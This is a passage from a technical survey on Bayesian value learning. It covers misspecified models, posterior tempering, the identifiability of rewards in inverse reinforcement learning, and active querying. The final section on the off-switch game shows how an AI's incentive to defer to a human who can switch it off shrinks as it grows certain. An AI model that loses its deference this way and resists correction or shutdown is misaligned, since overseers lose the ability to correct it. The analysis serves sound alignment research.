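With infinitely many candidates, the posterior may not even concentrate near the closest ones. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that it does under conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the model. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, used examples to show that giving prior weight to the neighbourhood of the closest candidate does not by itself guarantee this.

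### When the learner's actions select the evidence

In the skimming example, the assistant's beliefs don't affect how it writes its drafts. If they did, the closest hypothesis could depend on what the assistant wrote. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains that if the learner's mix of actions settles down, its posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that are closest under that mix. This result doesn't establish whether the mix settles down.

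Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, answered this for Thompson sampling with two arms and two candidate models. For each arm i, they define

Δᵢ = KL(truth‖model 2) − KL(truth‖model 1)

where both divergences concern the rewards of arm i. If Δᵢ is positive, pulling arm i favours model 1 on average. The long-run behaviour depends on the signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂, and on whether the two models favour the same arm. In the table below, model 1 favours arm 1 in every case except agreement.

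| Case | Condition | Beliefs in the long run | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both models favour the same arm | Settle on the model that fits that arm better | Zero if that arm is better, otherwise the gap between the arms |
| Self-confirming | Δ₁ > 0 > Δ₂ | Settle on one of the models, depending on early luck | Zero or the gap |
| Uniform dominance | Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same sign | Settle on the model that fits both arms better | Zero if that model favours the better arm |
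| Self-defeating | Δ₁ < 0 < Δ₂ | Never settle | A fixed fraction of the gap |

Suppose the assistant writes warm or curt drafts and the user gives each a numerical rating, with random variation of about one point. If she prefers warmth, the assistant expects average ratings of 7 for warm drafts and 5 for curt ones. If she prefers curtness, it expects the reverse. The ratings for a style support whichever hypothesis has the closer expected average, so the dividing line is 6.

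A generous user rates warm drafts 8 on average and curt drafts 6.5. She prefers warmth, but her ratings for curt drafts are closer to the 7 expected if she preferred curtness than to the 5 expected if she preferred warmth, so each curt draft tends to support the wrong hypothesis. In this self-confirming case, an assistant that happens to lean towards curtness early on writes more curt drafts, and their ratings strengthen its belief that she prefers them. The probability of a warm draft then shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each curt one, so the assistant writes only finitely many more warm drafts. After the last of these, it loses an average of 1.5 points per draft.

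With a correct model, the results of curt drafts could never favour a decoy over the truth. Here the truth isn't among the accounts the learner considers, so the results can favour one wrong account over the other. The favoured account only needs to predict the results better than its rival does, whereas a decoy has to predict them exactly.

A harsh user gives warm drafts 5.5 and curt drafts 4.5. Each style now scores lower than predicted by the account that recommends it, which is the self-defeating case. Whenever the assistant leans towards one style, the ratings push it back towards the other. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior keeps fluctuating, with a stable long-run distribution over all probabilities between 0 and 1. The average change in the log-odds must then be zero, which determines how often the assistant writes each style. Δ is −1 for warm drafts and +3 for curt ones,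 so three quarters of the drafts are warm. Each curt draft scores one point less than a warm one would, so the assistant loses an average of 0.25 points per draft.

Dai and colleagues list the regret under uniform dominance as zero, but this assumes that the better-fitting model recommends the better arm. Suppose one model predicts that a user will rate warm drafts 7 and curt ones 5, another predicts 2 and 3, and the user actually rates them 5 and 6. The first model is closer for both styles, so the assistant becomes sure of it and writes warm drafts, although the user prefers curt ones.

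The direction of an error can determine which case applies. In one of the paper's examples, a seller considers two possible levels of demand and misjudges how sensitive customers are to price. A seller who overestimates their sensitivity eventually settles on one price. One who underestimates it can alternate between two prices forever. The high price sells less than the seller expects at either level of demand, so the seller comes to believe demand is low and cuts the price. The low price then sells more than expected at either level, so the seller comes to believe demand is high and raises the price again.

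The signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂ don't depend on the rule for choosing actions, so beliefs are pushed in the same directions under any other rule that chooses actions from the posterior and keeps trying both arms. With more candidate models, permanent fluctuation among all of them requires increasingly special conditions, so Dai and colleagues expect beliefs in large model classes to narrow to one model or a few. Value learners usually consider many reward functions, so misspecification probably leads them to lasting certainty more often than to endless fluctuation.

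### Small errors in the posterior or the noise

A learner can have the right hypotheses and still go wrong if it computes the posterior inexactly, as most large systems must. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that even a small, constant error in each round can produce linear regret.

Suppose the assistant's exact posterior gives a 1% chance that warm drafts are better, and an approximation rounds this to zero. The KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior is only 0.01, so the approximation is excellent by that measure. But exact Thompson sampling would make about one draft in a hundred warm, and the approximate version never writes a warm draft. If curt drafts reveal nothing about which style is better, writing them changes neither probability.

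Phan and colleagues simulated a choice between two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, using a prior that strongly favoured the worse one. They ran 1,000 trials of 100 rounds each. A learner that sampled from a distribution with 0.3 times the correct standard deviation mostly chose the worse arm. One that used 4.5 times the correct standard deviation explored too much and also had more regret than exact Thompson sampling.

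Occasional random choices can repair the first kind of error. The learner picks a random arm with a probability that falls to zero slowly enough that the probabilities add up to infinity. A probability of 1/t in round t is enough, and leads to only seven or eight random choices on average in the first thousand rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that this makes regret grow more slowly than linearly, even when the approximation error is large, as long as the error is the kind that drops unlikely possibilities. *Variational inference*, a common fast approximation, tends to make this kind of error. Random choices can't repair an approximation that gives the worse arm a constant share of the probability, because the learner keeps choosing that arm even after the true posterior has concentrated.

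Wrong assumptions about noise can be just as damaging. In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) constructed problems where rewards depend linearly on d unknown weights. In these problems, if a learner assumes the wrong noise level, or the wrong spread of weights in its prior, its regret grows linearly for a number of rounds exponential in d.

In their construction, the learner tries two features once each and then tries the one that looks better again. If its assumptions are wrong, this selection slightly biases its estimate of the pair. A later action combines all the features from many such pairs, so the small biases add up. The learner must then choose between this action and doing nothing. The action may be better, but its estimated value is so low that the learner almost never tries it, and doing nothing provides no new evidence. The email assistant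 that stops showing drafts is stuck in a similar way.

The failure can occur even if the real observations contain less noise than the learner assumes, or none at all. A known safeguard is to draw from a wider distribution than the posterior, with a standard deviation about √d times the posterior's. Hamidi and Bayati show that a much smaller factor isn't enough in general, but that a nearly constant one is enough when the best actions are varied. They note that these concerns don't apply to the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits.

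Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) give a more reassuring result in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*. Their learner trains a model on earlier tasks, uses it to fill in the outcomes it hasn't seen, and acts on the completed data. Their bound on regret depends on the model's errors only through how well the model predicts outcomes before deployment, which a developer can measure. For a value learner, those outcomes would be reactions such as approvals, so the bound doesn't cover how well the emails serve a user who skims.

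### Giving evidence less weight

Tempering changes one term in Bayes' theorem. The learner raises the likelihood to a power η, usually between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the learner keeps its prior whatever the evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio raised to the power η.

With η = ½, an approval multiplies the email assistant's odds by √3 ≈ 1.73 instead of 3, and a rejection divides them by √7 ≈ 2.65 instead of 7. It now takes seven straight approvals, instead of four, to reach 39 to 1. Because the assistant starts from even odds, tempering has the same effect as keeping the ordinary update and raising the threshold to 39², or 1,521 to 1.

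With tempering, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a mistake to 1 in 1,521 for a tone-minded user who reads carefully, but a user who cares only about speed has to read about ten drafts instead of five or six. Tempering also helps with users who skim a little. The chance of wrong certainty falls from 19% to about 5% for a user who approves half her drafts, and from 63% to about 42% for one who approves 60%.

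For the user who approves 70%, tempering halves the drift to 0.093 per draft. The drift is still positive, so the learner still becomes wrongly certain, but after about 42 drafts instead of 23. No fixed η above zero can change the sign of the drift, so the dividing line remains at 64%.

However, tempering can correct a specific mistake exactly. If the user approves drafts five at a time after one glance, the five approvals carry roughly the information of one, and setting η = 1/5 stops the assistant from counting them as five. Tempering can also correct an overestimate of how careful the user is. In the earlier example of a single choice between two drafts, it changes the factor multiplying the odds from exp(1/β) to exp(η/β), which is what the learner would get by assuming a less careful user with parameter β/η.

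But tempering makes a correct model wrong. For rewards with normally distributed noise, setting η = ½ is equivalent to assuming twice the real noise variance. Hamidi and Bayati exploit this sort of mismatch, so a learner that chooses its own evidence can't count on tempering to keep it safe.

Statisticians call the version with a constant η below 1 the *fractional posterior*. Evidence still accumulates under it, so enough evidence will eventually make the learner certain. Miller and Dunson's *coarsened posterior* avoids this. It uses the probability that the model would produce data *close* to what the learner has seen, instead of exactly the same data. In a common approximation, this amounts to setting η = α/(α + n) after n observations, so all the evidence together never counts for more than α observations.

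With α = 10, the skimming user's log-odds level off at about 10 × 0.185, or odds of about 6 to 1. The assistant would keep showing her drafts unless an early run of approvals pushed the odds to the threshold. Six straight approvals are enough, and she gives them 12% of the time. For a genuine speed-only user, the log-odds approach 10 × 0.79, well above the threshold. So this α separates the two users in the long run, which no constant η can do. But α also has to reflect how wrong the model might be, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

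### Choosing the weight from the data

SafeBayes is the best-studied method for choosing η. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested it in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* on a problem where ordinary Bayesian inference fails badly.

In one version of the problem, half the data points lie at exactly (0, 0). The other half have an input between −1 and 1 and an output of zero plus random noise. The candidates are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and they all wrongly assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The flat line at zero is the true curve and the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence, and the prior gives flat lines substantial weight. In the experiments, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves as data accumulated, even though Berk's theorem suggests that it should find the flat line.

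This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts with an *average* over hypotheses. No single candidate allows the noise to vary with the input, but an average over many wiggly curves can imitate such noise. The average therefore assigns higher probability to the data than the best single candidate does, even though each curve in it is poor on its own. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression* in the 2017 version of the paper.

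SafeBayes looks for an η at which the posterior doesn't depend on such averaging. For each η on a list, it goes through the data in order. Before each observation it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones, then works out the expected loss if it drew a *single* hypothesis from that posterior and used it to predict. It chooses the η with the lowest total:

Σᵢ E[−log P(yᵢ | hypothesis)]

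where the expectation is over hypotheses drawn from the tempered posterior before observation i. A more conventional Bayesian choice of η would average the predictions before taking the logarithm, but this tends to select an η near 1 and doesn't solve the problem. With 100 data points, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. Ordinary Bayesian inference also did well once the researchers removed the points at (0, 0).

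For the skimming user, SafeBayes would on average leave η at 1. "Speed only" has the lower prediction loss, so the learner's total loss is lowest if it becomes sure of that account as quickly as possible. SafeBayes can help when the posterior fails to settle on the closest hypothesis, but the email assistant's problem is that the closest hypothesis is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm in their supplementary material that neither SafeBayes nor tempering in general can handle every kind of misspecification.

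The proofs also guarantee only that the learner approaches the best hypothesis on its list, so the developer has to make sure that the list contains a good one. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, Barron and Cover proved in 1991 that a method closely related to picking the most probable hypothesis finds the truth for any η below 1, but needs extra assumptions at η = 1. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) covers a wider family of regression models. It proves that for certain values of η, the tempered posterior concentrates on the best available approximation even if the assumed noise is badly wrong, as long as extreme observations are rare enough.

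### Evidence for sharper posteriors

Experiments with neural networks have often suggested the opposite. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that Bayesian networks for classifying images and text predicted worse than ordinary networks when they used the standard posterior. The Bayesian networks improved markedly with a *cold* posterior, which counts the evidence more than once, as if η were above 1.

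Researchers have since proposed several explanations. Aitchison (2021) pointed to how people build benchmark datasets. If they keep only images that several labellers agree on, each label is stronger evidence than one person's judgement, and a model that treats it as one judgement gives it too little weight. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) computed the posterior much more carefully and found little benefit from cooling. They attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. The usual likelihood doesn't handle data augmentation correctly.

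On Aitchison's explanation, η above 1 corrects a model that underestimates the strength of its evidence, and η below 1 corrects one that overestimates it. Either could suit a dataset of human comparisons, depending on how it was collected. The comparisons deserve extra weight if the developer discarded every one on which raters disagreed, but less if one tired rater produced them all in an afternoon.

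A recent system applies this kind of weighting to reward hypotheses. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, built BayesianPRM, a *process reward model*. Such a model scores each step of a language model's reasoning by the probability that continuing from there leads to a correct answer. BayesianPRM has 20 small networks that each predict this probability, and it treats each one as a hypothesis. To find out how reliable they are, the researchers use the results of 16 attempts to continue from each step. The ideal weight for a hypothesis is

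weight ∝ prior × likelihood^(1/β₁)

so 1/β₁ plays the role of η. (This β₁ is unrelated to the β of the noisily rational human.) A further network learns to predict the weights for steps where no such results are available.

The formula allows tempering, but the experiments used β₁ = 0.05, which corresponds to η = 20. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a 60% chance of success, another predicts 50%, and ten of the 16 attempts succeed. The ordinary likelihood ratio between them is 1.6 to 1, but η = 20 raises it to about 16,000 to 1. Qiao and colleagues also tried values of β₁ from 0.001 to 0.1, all of which sharpen the posterior, and reported none that flatten it. Both extremes of that range performed worse than 0.05.

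A second step lowers the weight of hypotheses that predict high rewards, which is a form of pessimism. The researchers included it because the language model in use is often weaker than the one that produced the training data, so the predicted chances of success tend to be too high.

The combination improved calibration on four benchmarks of reasoning about images. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from 26 percentage points for a standard process reward model to 19, which is still large. When the system picked the best of 16 answers, average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 55.4% for an unweighted average of the 20 networks. Both steps seem to help, since removing either one reduced accuracy by between about half a point and just over one point on each benchmark.

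These results don't show that a value learner should sharpen its posterior. BayesianPRM learns from attempts another model has checked against known answers, so its evidence is close to what it is supposed to predict. An email assistant using η = 20 would multiply its odds by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, after one approval from a user who may not have read the draft.

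## Proofs about what human behaviour cannot reveal

Sometimes two accounts of a person's values predict exactly the same behaviour, and then neither tempering nor any amount of behavioural data can distinguish them. The proofs concern *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited evidence of a given kind would single out one reward function.

### One behaviour, many reward functions

In the simplest case, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition behind this, which zero rewards always meet because it only requires that each of the person's actions lead to at least as much future reward, on average, as any alternative.

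A noisily rational person would choose at random if every outcome were worth the same to her, so her choices can rule out the zero reward. But they leave other reward functions open. Suppose a user has just written an email. She can send it, bin it, or ask a colleague to review it and then send or bin it. She discounts each later step by γ = 0.9. Here are two accounts of what she wants:

| Step | Reviews are a chore | Reviews are a pleasure |
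|---|---|---|
| Send without a review | 5 | 5 |
| Bin without a review | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for a review | −1 | 8 |
| Send after a review | 8 | −2 |
| Bin after a review | 0 | −10 |

Asking for a review and then sending the email is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 under the first account and 8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 6.2 under the second. After a review, sending the email is worth 8 more than binning it under both accounts. With β at 1, she asks for a review 77% of the time under either account, so an assistant that watched her forever could not tell whether she enjoys reviews or puts up with them.

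The second account comes from the first by *potential shaping*:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The potential Φ can assign any number to each situation. In the example, it is 10 for a reviewed email and 0 otherwise. The user therefore gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when she asks for the review and loses 10 one step later, and the two cancel after discounting.

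*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that a noisily rational expert's behaviour determines her reward function only up to a potential of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general sets of situations and actions. It adds that behaviour also does not determine rewards in situations the person never reaches, as with the email user who has never written a letter of condolence.

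Reward can also shift between the possible results of a single action. Suppose a curt email gets a quick answer half the time and offends the client half the time. A user who values the quick answer at 4 and the offended client at −2 expects 1 from writing it, and so does a user with those values swapped. Both write curt emails equally often, although one wants quick answers and the other enjoys giving offence. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this shift in reward *S′-redistribution*.

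### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function that turns a reward function into behaviour. The model's *ambiguity* is how it groups reward functions that produce the same behaviour. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learner will use the reward function, for example to find only the best *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) or to rank all policies.

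They work out how ambiguous the reward remains under three standard models of human behaviour. The first two are the optimal human and the noisily rational human. The third, the *maximum causal entropy* model, is a human who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It represents someone who avoids plans that fail after a single slip, such as a train journey with tight connections.

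| Human model | Changes to the reward that behaviour can't reveal | What the learner can still work out in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any that keep the same actions best | The best policies |
| Noisily rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

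An assistant can learn about a user's preferences from her mistakes. If the email user always asked for a review, the assistant would not know whether she would rather send an unreviewed email or discard it. But if she occasionally does each by mistake, the assistant can infer which she prefers from how often she does each.

The ambiguity of the last two models is therefore harmless if the environment and discount factor stay the same. An assistant that handles the same kinds of email can act on either account of reviews and make the same choices.

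### When the learner moves to a new environment

The guarantee fails if the environment changes. If the assistant finds a way to write curt emails that never offend anyone, each one is worth 4 to the user who wants quick answers and −2 to the user who enjoys giving offence. Skalse and Abate illustrate the same problem with a robot on a slippery grid, where a step to the right may carry it diagonally. Two reward functions favour moving right on this grid, but one of them favours moving left once the floor stops being slippery.

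They prove that after any change in how actions lead to results, however small, the learned reward function can rank policies in exactly the opposite order to the true one. For small changes, this requires extreme rewards. Suppose a curt email has a 50% chance of getting a quick answer and a 50% chance of offending the client. If a user valued a quick answer at −998 and an offended client at 1,000, the email would still be worth 1 to her on average. But if the chance of a quick answer rose to 51% and the chance of offending the client fell to 49%, the email's value would fall to about −19.

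Changing the discount factor γ has a similar effect when the rewards have been altered by potential shaping. If the potential Φ is 200 for a reviewed email, the shaped reward is 179 for asking for a review and −192 for sending the email afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is 6.2, the same as under the original rewards. With γ at 0.91, it falls to 4.3, which is less than the 5 from sending the email unreviewed, although the review would still be the better choice under the original rewards.

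These are worst cases, and few people value an offended client at 1,000. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the true reward function probably belongs to some restricted set and the learner searches only that set, a guarantee that holds within the set is enough. A prior that makes extreme rewards unlikely can therefore protect against small changes, but it helps less with large ones, since the two users who write curt emails have different rewards even though neither has extreme ones. A change in where tasks start does no harm.

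### Which errors in the human model are harmless

The results so far assume that the human model is right. Skalse and Abate also work out which errors in the model are tolerable. An error is tolerable if every reward function for which the model predicts a person's actual behaviour is equivalent to her true one. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies the same way.

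The optimal model is not robust to any error. The noisily rational model is much more robust. A learner that uses it will correctly identify the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least sometimes and the best action most often, but it will get the whole ranking of policies right only if the model's sole error is a wrong β. Likewise, the maximum causal entropy model gives the right ranking only if its sole error is in the weight on unpredictability.

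The user who skims her drafts does not meet even the looser condition. Suppose three drafts in ten deserve approval and she approves seven. She must then approve at least four of the seven bad ones, so approval is her most common response to a draft she should reject.

None of the three models tolerates an error about the discount factor or about how actions lead to results. Suppose reviews are a chore for the user, with γ at 0.9, but the assistant assumes that γ is 0.5 and that binning an email is always worth 0. Her choices show that asking for a review is worth 6.2 more than binning the email, and that sending a reviewed email is worth 8. To make these figures fit, the assistant needs a value r for the review itself such that

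r + 0.5 × 8 = 6.2

which gives r = 2.2 instead of −1. It concludes that she enjoys reviews. If a routine email is worth 3 with or without a review, the assistant will have it reviewed anyway, because it values that option at 2.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.7. Nothing in the calculation signals a problem. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, a wrong behavioural model still implies a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own.

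Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking, under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. With β at 1, a user who values warm drafts 0.001 more than curt ones picks the warm draft 50.025% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.975% of the time. Confusing these two users would do either of them very little harm. But choices show only how strong a preference is relative to the noise in the choices, so a user with a strong preference who chooses very carelessly would look the same, and the same mistake could harm her much more.

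### Values and planners

So far the learner has had a model of the human, whether correct or not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether it could also learn this model from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The learner knows her behaviour, p(R), perfectly and has to recover both p and R from it.

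They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is one line long, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Take a user who always picks curt drafts over warm ones. At least three pairs fit:

- She likes curt drafts, and her planner picks the best option.
- She likes warm drafts, and her planner picks the worst option.
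- She doesn't care, and her planner picks curt drafts out of habit.

The first user wants curt drafts, the second wants warm ones, and the third values neither. The noisily rational formula has the same ambiguity if β can be negative. A user with β = 1 who values a draft one unit more than the alternative picks it 73% of the time, and so does a user with β = −1 who values it one unit less.

Watching the person in other environments doesn't help, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in all of them. The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy the learner follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, the learner can't rule that reward function out.

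When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. If a pair fits the person's behaviour, adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns its program into one that generates that behaviour. So the program for a fitting pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The indifferent pair needs only that shortest program and an instruction to ignore the reward, which puts it close to the minimum. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

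They then argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than these. It has to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, so a description of the behaviour alone doesn't settle which behaviours are biased.

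This last step is weaker than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A reasonable pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that produces that behaviour might work by representing goals and pursuing them. If so, the reasonable pair would also be close to the minimum complexity.

The reversed hypothesis would still be almost as short as the original. A simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so if the reversal took ten more bits, the prior odds against it would be about a thousand to one. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and no observation of the person would ever change those odds.

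### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the set

To address this problem, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a learner should have some *normative assumptions* built in, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, which they could not do without sharing such assumptions.

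Fairly modest assumptions let a learner infer much more from behaviour. Requiring β to be positive rules out the reversed pair in the noisily rational model. Under Skalse and Abate's condition, a learner can find the best policy in the same environment if people take the best action more often than any other. But this must hold in every situation. A user may handle most emails sensibly but reliably send the wrong ones when she is angry, and a learner that assumed she was always sensible would infer that she likes quarrels.

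Observing the user in varied environments can resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping and redistribution. If the assistant watched her write to a client who never takes offence, it could soon tell whether she values quick answers or enjoys offending people. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing someone under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward function up to a constant. This result again requires a correct model of the human.

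*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward function can transfer to new environments without being fully identified. This requires that the ways in which actions lead to results in the training environments are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. However, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies two players, one of whom responds to the other, and finds that a single fixed pair of policies may not be enough to learn even a reward function that only preserves the responses.

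Other kinds of evidence also require assumptions. If the user says she regrets a curt email, the assistant can rule out indifference, provided it takes her at her word. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, though, her statement is more behaviour, which a perverse planner could also produce. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that if a model omits something relevant, the learned reward can reflect a person's beliefs or constraints as well as her preferences. For example, if the model doesn't account for a user writing curt emails because she is typing on a phone, she may appear to prefer them.

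The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann therefore partly succeeds. With suitable assumptions and varied evidence, a learner can narrow the possibilities enough to act well. But it can't check all of those assumptions against the behaviour they are meant to interpret, and if one is wrong, more data can make the learner confident in the wrong values.

### What happens to the learner's certainty

An exact Bayesian learner keeps its prior odds between reward functions that predict the same behaviour. If the assistant starts with odds of 4 to 1 that reviews are a chore rather than a pleasure, and both possibilities predict the same emails, the odds are still 4 to 1 after a million emails.

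The learner can still be confident. If it had started with odds of 99 to 1, it would remain 99% sure, and a developer could not tell from the posterior alone that the emails had added nothing to this confidence. The developer would have to compare the odds before and after the evidence. The prior may be well founded, for instance if it is based on surveys of other users. But if it is just a convenient default, the confidence is premature however much data the assistant has seen.

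A method that returns a single reward function hides the question of which equivalent function is correct. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how a *normalisation* can pick one function from each set of equivalent ones. One normalisation is to assume that binning an email is always worth 0, which selects the account on which reviews are a chore. That account is wrong if the user in fact hates to waste her colleague's work, because binning a reviewed email is then much worse for her than binning a fresh one. The error does no harm in the original environment, but it could matter if the assistant later has to decide what to do with reviewed emails in a new one.

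*Bayesian IRL* keeps a distribution over reward functions, but a fast approximation can make that distribution too narrow. Bajgar and colleagues describe an earlier method that tied its reward posterior to a single estimate of the *Q-values*, the long-run value of each action if the person acts optimally afterwards. A single set of Q-values implies a single best policy, so the method left out all uncertainty about which policy was best. Its reward posterior had much less variance than the exact one.

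Their own method, QVIRL, instead learns a distribution over the Q-values themselves and converts it into rewards:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the best action in the next situation)

Computing rewards from Q-values takes only this one step, whereas computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the whole planning problem. QVIRL also tracks how the Q-values vary together, which matters because behaviour reveals only differences between the Q-values of the actions available in a situation. In the email example, both Q-values after a review are 10 lower under the pleasure account, and a learner that treated them as independent would misstate its uncertainty.

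Bajgar and colleagues applied QVIRL to tasks as large as two Atari games, and they describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. It still relies on approximations, including normally distributed Q-values and a known β. It can represent uncertainty from scarce demonstrations or from different rewards that fit the same demonstrations, but not uncertainty about the human model itself.

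### Asking for the right demonstrations

A learner with a posterior can also use *active* IRL, in which it picks a starting situation and a person demonstrates what she would do from there. The obvious rule, asking for demonstrations where her next action is hardest to predict, doesn't distinguish randomness in her choices from the learner's ignorance of her preferences. Suppose the email user ends half her messages with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes" because she likes both equally. Her choice will always carry a full bit of uncertainty, so an assistant that followed this rule could keep asking about it.

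*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows that a published rule of this kind can fail completely. The test environment includes a jail that the demonstrator can't leave, where every action is equally good. The learner keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail, sometimes from the start, and learns nothing.

They propose two alternatives based on *expected information gain*, which is how much a demonstration is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty. Reward-EIG measures the information gained about the reward function, while PAC-EIG targets only what the learner needs to know to act well. In each situation, every alternative to the learner's current choice is either no better, slightly better, or better by more than an allowed margin. PAC-EIG requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about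 which of these is true for each alternative. The goal is a policy whose expected shortfall is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and the paper proves bounds on the expected number of demonstrations this takes.

The two goals can call for different questions. Once the assistant knows that a user prefers a reviewed email to an unreviewed one, it has little reason under PAC-EIG to ask how strong the preference is, but it may keep asking under Reward-EIG. Neither method can distinguish equivalent reward functions through more demonstrations in the same environment, because the expected information gain about the difference is zero. This does not matter for PAC-EIG while the learner stays in that environment, since equivalent functions imply the same policies there. A learner that will move needs demonstrations from other environments. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues mention work from 2024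 in which the learner chooses how actions lead to results before each demonstration. This could distinguish functions that differ by redistribution.

Active querying therefore reduces ignorance caused by too few demonstrations, and with varied environments it can also reduce some of the ambiguity, but it can't correct the assistant's model of the human. PAC-EIG's guarantee concerns the probability of a large shortfall *according to the learner's posterior*, and the method assumes that β is known. If the user is more careless than the assistant assumes, the assistant gives each demonstration too much weight, and it can reach its target confidence of 1 − δ and stop asking while the true risk of a large shortfall is still above δ.

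## Proofs and counterexamples about deference to people

A learner that has become wrongly certain usually can't detect the error, but a person with the power to overrule it might. *Deference* means letting that person decide instead of acting on the learner's own estimate. A developer could program a system to defer, but much of the theory looks for a system that defers because doing so serves its goal. The central proof shows that uncertainty about what a person wants can give a system this reason to defer, but later work has found many conditions under which the reason disappears.

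### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that is considering one action. The action is worth U to a human. The robot wants to maximise U, but has only a probability distribution over what U is. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

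For the email assistant, these are sending a draft, discarding it, and showing it to the user. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the expected value of waiting and that of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. A perfectly rational human who knows U allows the action exactly when U is at least zero, so waiting yields U when U is positive and zero otherwise. Neither acting at once nor switching off can do better. Δ is therefore never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good.

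The proof works only if the human's decision depends on U. Suppose the robot treated being switched off as a random event, unrelated to U, that it survives with probability p. Waiting would then be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better alternative, acting or switching itself off.

The theorem gives the sign of Δ but not its size. When the action looks good on average, Δ equals the average loss that the human would prevent. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, this comes to

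Δ = σ φ(μ/σ) − μ Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. With a mean of 1, the incentive shrinks very quickly as the robot becomes surer:

| Standard deviation | Probability that the action does harm | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

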